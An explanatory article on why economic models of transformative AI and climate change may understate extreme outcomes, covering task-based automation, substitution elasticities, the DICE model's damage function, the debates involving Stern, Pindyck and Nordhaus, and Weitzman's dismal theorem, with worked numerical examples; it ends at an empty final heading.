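# Extreme Outcomes and Abrupt Transitions in Economic Models of Transformative AI

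## What the range of an economic model's results depends on

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that can change economic growth, employment or human survival at least as much as the industrial revolution did. No economy has yet gone through such a change, so economists study it with models, which are sets of equations that turn assumptions about technology, firms and households into figures for output, wages and jobs. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity span orders of magnitude, and that forecasts of its effect on employment range from negligible to catastrophic.

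Part of this spread comes from disagreement about AI itself, and part comes from the models, whose equations determine which outcomes they can produce. Climate economists debated this problem first. Stern (2013), in *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change*, argued that the standard climate models came close to assuming modest damage and excluding catastrophe. Whether his criticism also applies to economic models of AI is an open question, and the answer may differ between models.

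### The parts of a model

Suppose AI halves the cost of reviewing a contract. A study of law firms alone would take wages and prices elsewhere as given and count the money saved and the jobs lost. A general-equilibrium model solves for prices, wages and quantities in all markets together. In such a model, clients spend the money they save on other things, former contract reviewers look for work elsewhere and push down wages there, and the owners of computers earn more.

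An integrated assessment model links an economy to a physical or technical process, such as warming or the growth of computing power, and lets each affect the other. The best-known example is the economist William Nordhaus's climate model, DICE. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces production through a damage function, the formula that turns a hazard into lost output. *GATE*, from the research organisation Epoch AI (2025), applies the same design to AI. Investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI.

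Many growth models have a balanced growth path, on which output, capital and consumption all grow at the same constant rate. Modellers use it as a baseline for measuring the effects of a disturbance. Korinek and colleagues, for example, chose a form for technical progress that helps their economy stay on such a path when there is no AI, and they express AI's effects as differences from the path without AI.

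Economists usually model automation by dividing production into tasks that either people (labour) or machines and software (capital) can do. A job is a bundle of these tasks. In *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the theory and evidence, firms give each task to the input with the lower unit cost. If a paralegal earns 40 dollars an hour and reviews two contracts an hour, each review costs 20 dollars, and the firm switches to software once software can do it for less. This displaces workers from the task, but it also lowers costs, which raises output, and new tasks may appear that people do better. Whether workers gain or lose overall depends on the relative sizes of these effects.

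The range also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities used when their relative price changes by one percent. Tasks are complements when the elasticity is below 1, so the scarce one limits output, and substitutes when it is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

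A small calculation shows how much the results depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks and half a unit of each, which together give an output of 1. AI then multiplies the amount of the first task, while people still supply half a unit of the second. In the production function that Korinek and colleagues and many others use, an elasticity of 0.5 gives output Y = 4 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the amounts of the two tasks. An elasticity of 2 gives Y = ½(√y₁ + √y₂)².

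| Amount of the automated task | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Without limit | approaches 2 | grows without limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks is 0.5, unlimited AI labour in the first can at most double output. If the workers it displaces all move to the second task, output can at most quadruple, so what happens to displaced workers matters as much here as a large change in technology. GATE models both extremes, one in which displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks and one in which they leave the labour force permanently.

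The evidence does not establish the value of the elasticity. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which originates from one estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge that other estimates fall both above and below 1.

### Smooth adjustment and the alternatives

Smooth adjustment is the assumption that labour, capital and prices move gradually and continuously to their new levels, without collapse or self-reinforcing decline. In *Where Danger Lurks*, Blanchard (2014), then head of research at the International Monetary Fund, explained how mainstream macroeconomics came to rely on it. From the 1970s economists wanted models in which people form sensible expectations about the future, but these were hard to solve unless small shocks had small effects and a shock twice as large had exactly twice the effect. Economists adopted this property, linearity, for convenience,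 and a quarter century of unusually calm economic data then gave them little reason to doubt it. By Blanchard's account, they came to believe that the economy really behaved that way, until the financial crisis of 2008.

A non-smooth transition is a change in which a small difference in a cause produces a jump, a reversal, a runaway path or a lasting loss. One form is the threshold. For example, a central bank can answer a downturn by cutting interest rates only until they get close to zero, after which another downturn of the same size does more harm. Before the crisis, rates were roughly 4 percent, and Blanchard recalls that most central bankers thought this left them plenty of room, but it turned out to be too little.

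The range also depends on feedback loops, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. During the euro area debt crisis, financially weak governments hurt the banks that held their bonds, and the banks then needed public money, which weakened the governments further. If each job lost leads to 0.5 further job losses, total losses are twice the original. At 0.9, they are ten times the original, and at one or more they grow without limit. A modest change in the strength of the loop can therefore turn a downturn into a collapse.

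The same arithmetic can also produce runaway growth. If better AI raises output and higher output funds better AI, each round may add more than the last. Whether a growth model produces this result depends on how quickly the returns to further investment decline.

Lasting loss needs neither a sudden jump nor a loop. Stern criticized climate models for usually subtracting damage from one year's output and leaving the sources of future output almost untouched. That treatment suits a drought that ruins a harvest, but not a flood that forces people to abandon a city, because the buildings, infrastructure and working relationships are gone in every later year too. Stern proposed letting damage fall on capital, land, productivity or learning instead. A comparable case in the economics of AI is a worker who loses an occupation and never finds another.

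### Why a range comes out narrow

A model may yield only mild results because the modeller varied its parameters too little. *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (2018) separates parametric uncertainty, which concerns the values of the numbers in the equations, from structural uncertainty, which concerns the form of the equations. Parametric uncertainty is easier to explore, since one can rerun the same model with other inputs, but the modeller decides how far the inputs may vary. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020), for instance, the economic shocks take only a limited set of values, partly so that the results do not depend too heavily on extreme events. This limit is reasonable, because unbounded shocks can make the price of risk infinite and leave the model without a solution, but it also means that no run includes the most extreme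 shocks.

In other models, the equations cannot produce an extreme result, whatever numbers go into them. Rising temperatures thaw permafrost, which releases methane, which warms the planet further. The version of DICE at that time had no such feedback, and no choice of values for its existing parameters could create it. A common shortcut in economics treats the effect of a shock on the whole economy as proportional to the size of the shock. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) dropped this shortcut and allowed for how hard it is to replace one input with another. This change to the equations almost tripled their estimate of how much the oil shocks of the 1970s affected world output.

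A comparison of six leading climate models, cited in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018), found that parametric uncertainty mattered more than differences in model structure. This is evidence against attributing everything to structure, but such a comparison can't detect the effect of a feature that all the models lack. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests structure more directly by swapping whole modules, including rival damage functions, and varying the parameters within each. However, every module comes from earlier published work, so the test excludes any effect that nobody has modelled.

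Finally, a modeller may leave the extreme outcome out altogether. A model without war or human extinction has no variable for them, whereas a model that includes unemployment may have equations that cannot drive it very high. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of limit in their paper. Their model includes unemployment but not the feedback in which job losses depress spending and so cause more job losses. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, business cycles and financial disruption, any of which, they write, could be important in any of their scenarios.

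Stern did not object to leaving things out of a model to make it usable, but he argued that "omissions from a model should not imply omissions from the argument". Blanchard offered a more forgiving rule. Economists could keep their ordinary models for ordinary times and use separate ones to warn of approaching danger, since they might not be able to build a single model of both. But this works only if policy keeps the economy well away from the places where it malfunctions. An economy in the middle of a transition to transformative AI may not meet that condition.

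### Forecasts, scenarios and probabilities

Results that look alike on a chart can mean different things. A point forecast is a single expected figure, such as a 2 percent gain in output by a certain year. A scenario is one path computed from chosen assumptions, with no probability attached. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their three scenarios, which they call neither predictions nor equally likely possibilities. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume that transformative AI exists and reason from there, claiming only that its probability was not zero. Such exercises can show what would follow from an assumption, but they cannot yield an average, and the gap between the mildest and most extreme scenarios does not measure anyone's uncertainty. *The use of multiple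 models within an organisation* (2020) adds that none of the scenarios will actually occur.

A probability distribution assigns a chance to every outcome, and only a distribution has a tail, the unlikely extreme end, good or bad. In a thin tail, extremes soon become too rare to matter. Under the normal distribution, an event at least four standard deviations above the average is about 700 times less likely than one at least two above it. In a fat tail, the probability falls more slowly, as a power of the size of the event. If it falls with the square of the size, doubling the size makes the event only four times less likely, and rare extremes can dominate the average. If doubling the size cuts the probability by half or less, the average is infinite.

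Even a tail with only one outcome can greatly change a model's mean. Suppose Model A gives output gains from AI of 1, 2 or 3 percent, each equally likely, so its mean is 2 percent. Model B gives the same distribution of gains with probability 0.97 and a loss of 60 percent with probability 0.03. Its mean is 0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 60, or 0.14 percent, so the small chance of a large loss removes almost all of the expected gain. The median is still 2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of outcomes still runs from 1 to 3 percent. A summary with only the median and the 90 percent range would therefore be identical for the two models.

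Simulation can also miss the difference, because someone who ran Model B twenty times with random draws would have a 54 percent chance of never seeing the disaster. The mean is also very sensitive to the probability of disaster, which nobody can measure well. At a probability of 1 percent, the expected gain is 1.38 percent; at 3.2 percent, it is about zero; and at 5 percent, there is an expected loss of 1.1 percent.

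The mean understates the harm if people mind large losses more than they value gains of the same size. Under a standard assumption that each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, Model B is as bad as a certain loss of about 0.8 percent. Replacing the disaster with a 3 percent chance that output triples raises the mean to 7.9 percent and again leaves the median unchanged.

It makes sense to ask of any economic model of AI which inputs vary and how far, and whether its equations rule out some outcomes whatever the inputs. Another question is what produces extreme outcomes in the model, if anything does. The source could be a wide distribution for some input, an equation whose result can jump or grow explosively, or a separate event with its own probability.

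## The DICE climate model: smooth growth and low damages

Much of the argument about narrow ranges in climate economics concerns DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). Nordhaus built the first version around 1990 and has revised it several times. The United States and other governments have used it to calculate the social cost of carbon, the harm that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does over all later years, in present-day money. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the current version, DICE-2023.

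### How the model works

In DICE the world is one economy that makes one good, which people either consume or invest. Before climate effects, output is A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, where K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is total factor productivity, the output that a combined unit of labour and capital yields. Barrage and Nordhaus take population from United Nations projections and the growth of A from studies of long-run growth. Both follow fixed paths whatever the climate does, so warming cannot kill workers, put them out of work or slow invention.

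This formula is a Cobb-Douglas production function. It gives capital and labour an elasticity of substitution of 1, so losing half of the world's capital would cut output by only 19 percent. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that substitution may be less smooth where producers have only a few processes to choose from.

Production releases carbon dioxide, and the amount per unit of output falls by about 1.5 percent a year at first. Climate policy can remove a further fraction, μ. The remaining emissions build up in the atmosphere, and each doubling of the concentration eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. Unlike earlier versions, DICE-2023 has land and oceans absorb a smaller share of emissions as cumulative emissions grow. In tests, this part of the model followed the historical record closely but matched detailed carbon-cycle models poorly for a very large release.

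Warming then lowers output through the damage function. If T is the warming in degrees since preindustrial times, the lost share of output is

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

or about 0.35 percent times the square of the warming. The coefficient comes from the working-paper version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*. The loss is 1.4 percent of output at 2 °C, 3.1 percent at 3 °C, 5.5 percent at 4 °C and 12.5 percent at 6 °C. Of the 3.1 percent at 3 °C, 1.6 points come from a synthesis of published studies and 1 point from a study of tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. The last half point is the authors' own judgement of what the studies miss.

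Cutting emissions also reduces output. In 2020, cutting a fraction μ of emissions costs a share of output equal to 0.109 × μ^2.6, so halving emissions costs 1.8 percent of output and eliminating them costs 10.9 percent. The cost of eliminating them falls on a fixed schedule to 2.7 percent by 2100.

In DICE, a single planner for the whole world chooses how much to invest and how much to cut emissions in each period to maximize total welfare. Welfare is the sum over all periods of population times the wellbeing from average consumption, with later periods counting for less. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* gives the resulting rule that the planner cuts emissions in each period until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the harm that tonne would do. The planner also knows in advance what cuts will cost and how much harm warming will do, so nothing in the model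 comes as a surprise. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* points out that this foresight is a simplification.

The published results look mild. If 2023 policies continue, the planet warms by 3.6 °C by 2100 and climate damages reach 4.4 percent of that year's output. The planner's preferred policy limits warming to 2.6 °C and damages to 2.3 percent. It raises the present value of all consumption by 120 trillion dollars, or 1.8 percent.

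### Growth outruns damage

An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is 7.2 times as large after a century. If the planet has warmed by 6 °C by then and the damage function reduces output by 12.5 percent, the economy is still 6.3 times its starting size. Average growth over the century falls from 2 to 1.86 percent a year, and the economy reaches that size about seven years later than it would have without the damage.

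Under the formula, damage would cancel the whole century of growth only at nearly 16 °C of warming. This is why varying the inputs within any sensible range never yields a poorer future, though Barrage and Nordhaus say that the formula is not well suited to warming above 4 °C. They also ran a damage function from Howard and Sterner that is about three times as severe, with a loss of 9 percent at 3 °C. Even with this function, the loss at 6 °C is 36 percent, and output is still 4.6 times as large as at the start.

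Assumed productivity growth affects future output much more than climate damage does. According to the working paper, the 1992 version of DICE put world output in 2100 at 109 trillion dollars, and the 2016 version at 816 trillion. Much of the increase comes from a change in how Nordhaus compared prices between countries, and the rest comes from more optimistic growth assumptions. The paper calls this record "a complete disaster".

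The published paper does describe one economic collapse, which would result from climate policy. Holding warming to 1.5 °C would require emissions to fall almost to zero within five years. That would mean either a fall in output of around 75 percent or an implausibly fast cut in emissions, so Barrage and Nordhaus treat the target as infeasible and add that no economic model could realistically capture such a change.

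### If warming slows growth

In DICE, climate damage lowers output almost only in the year it occurs, an assumption that Stern criticised. Warming might instead slow growth, for example by diverting research money into repairs, and each year's loss would then compound. The table compares the two cases for an economy that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year.

| Effect of warming | Output after 100 years (start = 1) | Loss after 100 years | Loss after 200 years |
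|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 12.5 percent lower | 6.3 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Growth of 1.75 percent | 5.7 | 22% | 39% |
| Growth of 1.5 percent | 4.4 | 39% | 63% |
| Growth of 1 percent | 2.7 | 63% | 86% |

Lowering growth by 0.14 percentage points a year does as much harm over a century as the 12.5 percent loss that DICE's formula gives for 6 °C. Growth normally varies from year to year by many times that amount, so it is hard to tell from historical data whether such an effect exists. Studies that use similar data and methods reach very different answers.

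Whether warming reduces growth or only the level of output has a large effect on policy. In 2015 Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz, then at Stanford, altered DICE so that warming slowed growth, and estimated a social cost of carbon of about $220 a tonne, against the $37 that the US government then used. But the growth version can exaggerate damages, because a permanent cut in growth would keep widening the loss forever, even if warming stopped and people adapted. The truth may lie between the two, with some damage lasting and some fading, though DICE's formula is close to the mild end.

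### How much the modeller decides

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called models like DICE "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". His first complaint was that modellers choose their inputs so freely that they can obtain almost any result they want. Nordhaus had found that modest early emissions cuts were best and that the social cost of carbon was about 20 dollars a tonne or less. Stern, in his 2007 review for the British government, used the same type of model and arrived at more than 200 dollars. Pindyck argued that each would have reached the other's conclusion with the other's inputs.

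Much of the gap came from the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists reduce the value of future gains and losses. In the simplest case it equals δ + η × g, where δ is how much less people care about wellbeing simply because it comes later, η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and g is the growth of consumption. With growth of 2 percent, Nordhaus's choices (δ of 1.5 percent and η of 2) gave 5.5 percent, while Stern's (δ near zero and η of 1) gave about 2 percent. A million dollars of damage a century from now is worth about 4,700 dollars today at 5.5 percent and 138,000 dollars at 2 percent. Economists can't settle by evidence alone how much people ought to care about later generations.

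DICE-2023 supports Pindyck on this point. Its social cost of carbon for 2020 varies widely with the discount rate, from 32 dollars at a constant 5 percent to 485 dollars at 1 percent. Yet the temperatures in the working paper imply that the climate loss in 2100 ranges only from about 1.2 to 3.2 percent of output across the same discount rates.

Pindyck also objected that the damage function had no basis in theory or data. Barrage and Nordhaus answer that recent reviews support a quadratic formula, in which damages rise with the square of warming. But the exponent matters most at high warming, where there is the least evidence. If the loss at 3 °C is 3.1 percent, as in DICE, but rises with the fourth power of warming instead of the square, the loss at 2 °C is 0.6 percent instead of 1.4 percent. At 6 °C it is 50 percent instead of 12.5 percent.

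Pindyck's last complaint was about catastrophe. The studies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had surveyed implied roughly a 5 percent chance that doubling the concentration of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 7 °C. Pindyck thought too little was known to give even this figure, because it depends on feedback loops whose strength nobody can yet measure. But a wide distribution for warming makes little difference if the damage function assigns a modest loss to every temperature. At 7 °C, DICE's formula reduces output by 17 percent, and an economy that had grown 2 percent a year for a century would still be six times its original size after that loss.

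### Risks that the formula leaves out

Stern was less concerned with the choice of numbers than with what climate scientists expected in a world 4 °C warmer. Much of southern Europe might look like the Sahara, and the loss of Himalayan snow and ice could disrupt the water supply of billions of people. Hundreds of millions might have to move, causing severe and extended conflict. Stern put the chance of eventually reaching 4 °C or more at 20 to 60 percent on the emissions path of the time. The current DICE damage function reduces output by 5.5 percent at 4 °C, slightly less than three years of growth at 2 percent.

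He objected that such outcomes were too likely to leave out, though he didn't claim to know what would happen at 4 °C or offer a rival formula. He also noted that the climate models on which the economic models rely have trouble reproducing past abrupt changes, such as the Sahara's shift from green to desert between 9,000 and 5,000 years ago. On this account, the economic models start with too narrow a range of outcomes and narrow it further.

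Barrage and Nordhaus have since added tipping points to DICE, using the work of Dietz, Rising, Stoerk and Wagner (2021). That study combined published research on eight tipping points, including thawing permafrost, in one model. It estimated that together they raise the social cost of carbon by about 25 percent, with roughly a 10 percent chance that they more than double it. In DICE, they appear as an average loss of 1 percent of output at 3 °C, which rises with the square of the temperature like all other damage.

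This step removes much of what makes a tipping point dangerous. The extra loss rises with no threshold, reaching 0.4 percent at 2 °C and 1.8 percent at 4 °C. It also disappears if the temperature falls, whereas a collapsed ice sheet does not come back when the air cools. The single figure is the same for a certain loss of 1 percent as for a one in fifty chance of losing half of all output, because both average 1 percent.

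Yongyang Cai, Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek built a version of DICE that includes randomness. In 2013 Pindyck singled it out as an exception among models that mostly ignored uncertainty or handled it by rerunning a fixed model with different inputs. In Cai and Lontzek's 2019 paper, both economic growth and a climate tipping point are random, and the planner has to decide on emissions without knowing when either will turn out badly. They found that these risks strongly affect the social cost of carbon, which itself becomes random and can vary widely over time.

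### The speed of cutting emissions

Michael Grubb, Claudia Wieners and Pu Yang criticised how DICE models the cost of cutting emissions in 2021. In the model, the cost in a given year depends only on the size of that year's cut and on the date, so halving emissions in 2050 costs the same whether they have fallen steadily for decades or only began to fall a few years before.

Power stations and vehicles last for years, however, and scrapping them early is expensive. New industries also need time to grow, and their products get cheaper as firms make more of them. Grubb and his colleagues argued that DICE ignores these effects and so undervalues early emissions cuts, which make later cuts easier and cheaper. In DICE, costs instead fall on a fixed schedule, so a planner gains by waiting.

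DICE-2023 represents inertia crudely, by limiting how fast the share of emissions that policy removes can rise. The limit is 12 percentage points every five years, so going from the present 5 percent to 100 percent takes about 40 years. Below that limit, faster cuts carry no extra cost. In the working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus call the evidence that innovation responds to prices and regulation overwhelming, but say they left this response out because economists understand it poorly and it is hard to compute. The omission also excludes some favourable outcomes. A clean technology that gets cheaper as it spreads, and spreads faster as it gets cheaper, could make emissions fall suddenly, which the DICE equations do not allow.

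### The case for DICE

Barrage and Nordhaus accept many of these criticisms. They write that the studies behind their damage estimate generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest, and that their formula does not reflect concerns about thresholds. They also attach what they call a warning label to the formula for large temperature increases. They defend the model partly by what it is used for. A simple model can show clearly how consumption today trades off against consumption later, and researchers can run a small one many times with different inputs to explore uncertainty.

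They also say that a formula suited to 1 to 4 °C is enough, because their scenarios stay within that range for the first hundred years. This is fair for the planner's preferred policy, but less convincing for the baseline. In the working paper, warming levels off below 3 °C under the preferred policy and reaches 5.4 °C by 2150 in the baseline. DICE's discount rate gives those later years little weight, but the rate Stern chose would give them much more.

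Another defence of DICE is that other models give similar estimates. At a constant 2 percent discount rate, DICE-2023 gives a social cost of carbon of 176 dollars for 2020. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022), which used probability distributions for growth, climate and damage, gives an average of 185 dollars at a near-term rate of 2 percent. This agreement is reassuring about the average, but the second study's 5 to 95 percent range runs from 44 to 413 dollars, while DICE gives one figure for each scenario.

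In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) accepted that unlikely disasters can be extremely important. But he concluded that nobody had shown that they outweigh every other consideration in climate policy, as the economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem suggests they could.

DICE can also support strict climate policy without modeling a catastrophe. The 2 °C limit passes its cost-benefit test when the discount rate is 2 percent or when Howard and Sterner's damage function replaces the standard one. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (2020) reached the conclusion in its title using an older version of DICE with an updated damage function. DICE may therefore be useful to a government deciding only whether to cut emissions faster, even though it provides almost no information about how severe climate damages could become.

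### Damage estimates since 2024

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a far higher estimate of climate damages in *Nature*. The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that they used data for regions within countries to relate past changes in temperature and rainfall to economic growth, then projected the effects forward. They found that by mid-century incomes would be 19 percent lower than without climate change, regardless of emissions in the meantime. DICE's formula gives a loss of 1.4 percent at 2 °C. Central banks used the study widely, and the Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, based its damage scenarios on it.

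Two critical commentaries on the paper appeared in *Nature* in August 2025, and critics traced much of the result to faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan. The authors told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the issues raised and had corrected both the data and the method. According to the Potsdam Institute, the changes went beyond what *Nature* would accept as a correction, so the authors retracted the paper in December 2025 and said they would submit a new version. Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reports that the revised analysis showed a smaller effect than the original.

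The retraction removes a prominent high estimate, but it isn't evidence for a low one. It does show how fragile such estimates can be, since yearly effects on growth are small and a few bad records can change the estimates greatly. The retraction was awkward for central bankers because, as the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* notes, they had just updated their scenarios with the study's results.

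*Recalibrating Climate Risk*, published in February 2026 by the University of Exeter and the financial think tank Carbon Tracker (2026), draws on the judgement of more than 60 climate scientists from 12 countries. It finds that many economic models miss extreme events and compounding shocks, and that their assumptions break down at higher levels of warming. According to Altiorem's summary, *Recalibrating climate risk*, Carbon Tracker's founder Mark Campanale criticises quadratic damage functions in the foreword for ignoring tipping points, and objects to the assumption of uninterrupted growth of 3 percent a year. At that rate the economy would be 19 times as large after a century as it is now, and the 12.5 percent loss at 6 °C would still leave it almost 17 times as large.

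Campanale also told E&E News (*Investors delude themselves on climate impacts, report says*) that projections of a drag on world output of 0.5 percent a year or less had made investors complacent. If 0.5 percent means that output is that far below its baseline every year, the loss is hardly noticeable, but if it means that annual growth is half a percentage point lower, output is 39 percent below its baseline after a century.

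The scientists' judgements are good evidence about the hazards, such as how often droughts and floods might strike in the same year. They are weaker evidence about how much a given hazard would reduce output, because that depends on how well trade, migration and rebuilding can offset the damage.

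## Weitzman's dismal theorem: when unlikely disasters dominate the average

DICE subtracts a modest loss from output at every temperature in its usual range, so the average loss over those temperatures is also modest. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens to such averages when nobody can rule out losing almost everything. His answer, the dismal theorem, was that under certain conditions the average is infinite, and if the modeller makes it finite, its size depends mainly on assumptions about the very worst outcomes.

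### The value of a sure unit of future consumption

Weitzman's model has only two dates, today and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption today is set to 1. Consumption at the later date, C, is uncertain and accounts for growth, climate damage, and the cost of adapting and cutting emissions.

The formula U = C^(1−η) / (1−η) gives a person's wellbeing from consumption C, where η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, the same η that enters the discount rate in DICE. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because a person's dislike of gambling a given percentage of consumption is the same whether they are rich or poor. The wellbeing from one extra unit of consumption, the marginal utility, is C^−η. If η is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them.

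Weitzman then asks how much consumption people would give up today for one extra unit guaranteed at the later date. Apart from an allowance for impatience, the answer is the average of C^−η over all possible outcomes. A cost-benefit study needs this number to convert future benefits into present ones, and Weitzman uses it as his main measure of the cost of uncertainty.

Suppose consumption later will almost certainly equal consumption today, so that average marginal utility, relative to today's, is close to 1. Now add a 0.1 percent chance that consumption falls to 1 percent of today's level. With η at 2, marginal utility in that case is 1 / 0.01², or 10,000. Multiplied by its probability of 0.001, this adds 10 to the average, raising it from 1 to about 11. Expected consumption falls by only about 0.1 percent, but the unlikely outcome accounts for 91 percent of the value of a future unit of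 consumption.

### Why limited data produce a fat tail

The example assumes a disaster. Weitzman's theorem concerns how much probability an economist should assign to disasters given only limited evidence.

He works with the logarithm of C, which measures total growth between the two dates. Suppose first that it follows a normal distribution with a known average m and a known standard deviation s, which measures its spread. The value of a sure future unit is then

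E[M] = exp(−δ − η × m + ½ × η² × s²)

where exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and δ is impatience over the whole interval. The value is finite for every s, though it rises very quickly. With δ and m at zero and η at 2, it is 1.6 when s is 0.5, 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 66 million when s is 3. In yearly terms, the same formula gives an interest rate of δ + η × g − ½ × η² × s². The first two terms are the ones over which Stern and Nordhaus disagreed, and the third is the effect of uncertainty.

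In reality nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it. Weitzman supposes they have n observations of past growth, which loosely represent the findings of n studies, and a prior belief about s. He gives each possible s an initial weight proportional to s^−k, because only a rule of this form is unaffected by the units of measurement. A larger k means stronger prior knowledge that the spread is not huge.

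Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, combines the data with this prior to give a distribution for s. Averaging the normal curves over this distribution gives the predictive distribution, which describes what someone with this evidence should expect. It is a Student t-distribution, which looks almost exactly like the normal curve in the middle but has a power-law tail, where the density is proportional to the distance from the centre raised to the power −(n + k).

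That change makes the average infinite. At a distance x below the centre, marginal utility grows as e^(η × x), while the density falls only as x^−(n+k). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so for any finite amount of data and any η above zero, beyond some point worse outcomes add more to the average. The normal curve falls fast enough to prevent this. The result does not require starting from a normal curve, because even if growth has a fixed worst case for each value of s, the worst case is unknown when s is unknown.

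How seriously to take the infinity depends partly on the consumption levels at which it arises. If η is 2 and the density falls as the tenth power of x, the product of density and marginal utility starts rising at x = 5, where consumption is 0.7 percent of today's. If the density falls as the hundredth power, the product starts rising only at x = 50, where consumption is about 2 × 10⁻²² of today's. In an economy of 100 trillion dollars, that is roughly two millionths of a cent for the whole world.

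### A floor under consumption

Weitzman set a floor, D, below which consumption can't fall, so his case does not rest on an infinite result. He tied D to the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people demand to accept small risks of death. If someone wants an extra 10 percent of consumption to accept a one in a thousand chance of dying, the value is 100 times their consumption, which is roughly what studies find.

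In Weitzman's version, D is the starvation level, and the wellbeing of someone who dies is zero. Call the value of a statistical life λ, measured in multiples of consumption. The floor that makes the two consistent is

D = [1 + (η − 1) × λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

which for η = 2 is simply 1 / (1 + λ). A λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption, where marginal utility is 10,000. But what is at stake is the survival of civilization, or perhaps of life on Earth, and Weitzman thought that this should have a much higher value. A λ of 1,000 puts the floor at 0.1 percent and marginal utility there at a million, so a 0.1 percent chance of reaching the floor adds 1,000 to the average instead of 10.

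The effect on policy is also large. Weitzman calculated that with λ at 1,000 and a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people would give up 83 percent of their consumption to eliminate that risk. With λ at 100, the same formula gives 33 percent. Nobody knows the right value of λ to within a factor of ten.

With any given floor, enough data will eventually bring the average to its true value, but however much data there is, a low enough floor will make the average as large as one likes. Weitzman therefore rejected the reply that modellers can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail, since the result would depend on where they cut it. He wanted simulations to include losses of 99 percent of consumption or more, and to sample the worst outcomes far more often than their probability alone would justify. Otherwise, he argued, modellers should explain why the tail does not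 matter.

### Nordhaus on the conditions

Nordhaus used earthquakes to explain what it means for a tail to dominate. Planners who consider only earthquakes likely at least once a century might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They then repeat the analysis to include rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance settles at 150 metres, the tail matters but the planners still have an answer. If it goes to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres and never settles, no best policy exists. The dismal theorem describes the second case, and Nordhaus argued that the theorem needs special assumptions.

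A fat tail alone does not make the average infinite. Suppose that each tenfold fall in consumption is 1,000 times less likely than the one before. If η is 2, each fall also multiplies marginal utility by 100, so worse outcomes add less and less to the average, and it stays finite. Weitzman gets an infinite average because he puts the power law on the logarithm of consumption, which makes the tail far fatter. Going from a ten-billionth of today's consumption to a ten-billionth of that multiplies marginal utility by 10²⁰. If the probability falls with the tenth power of the logarithm, the same step reduces it by a factor of only about 1,000.

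Nordhaus then estimated how fat the tail of real economic disasters has been, using data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He measured the change over every ten-year period and found declines of at least 15 percent in 11 percent of cases and declines of more than half in 1.1 percent. In a power law, the exponent shows how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. His estimates of the exponent ranged from 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the sample. He concluded that with an exponent of 3, the average would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find.

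This evidence is weaker than Nordhaus suggests. His exponent describes the chance of a decline at least as large as a given size, and for that measure the average becomes infinite once risk aversion reaches the exponent, not the exponent plus one. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion therefore only has to reach 3 for the average to be infinite. For the largest disasters he found an exponent of about 2.3, although these estimates are imprecise and rest on a few countries. Also, a country that collapses can still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would not be true in a global collapse.

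He also objected that the theorem puts a price on future consumption without including any policy. A large expected loss justifies a large expense only if the expense reduces the loss. If asteroids could cause unlimited harm but nobody could deflect the worst ones, those asteroids would be irrelevant to the choice of policy.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) acknowledged that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions. In the later paper, he added that other hazards might meet the theorem's conditions even if climate change does not.

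### Pindyck on thin tails

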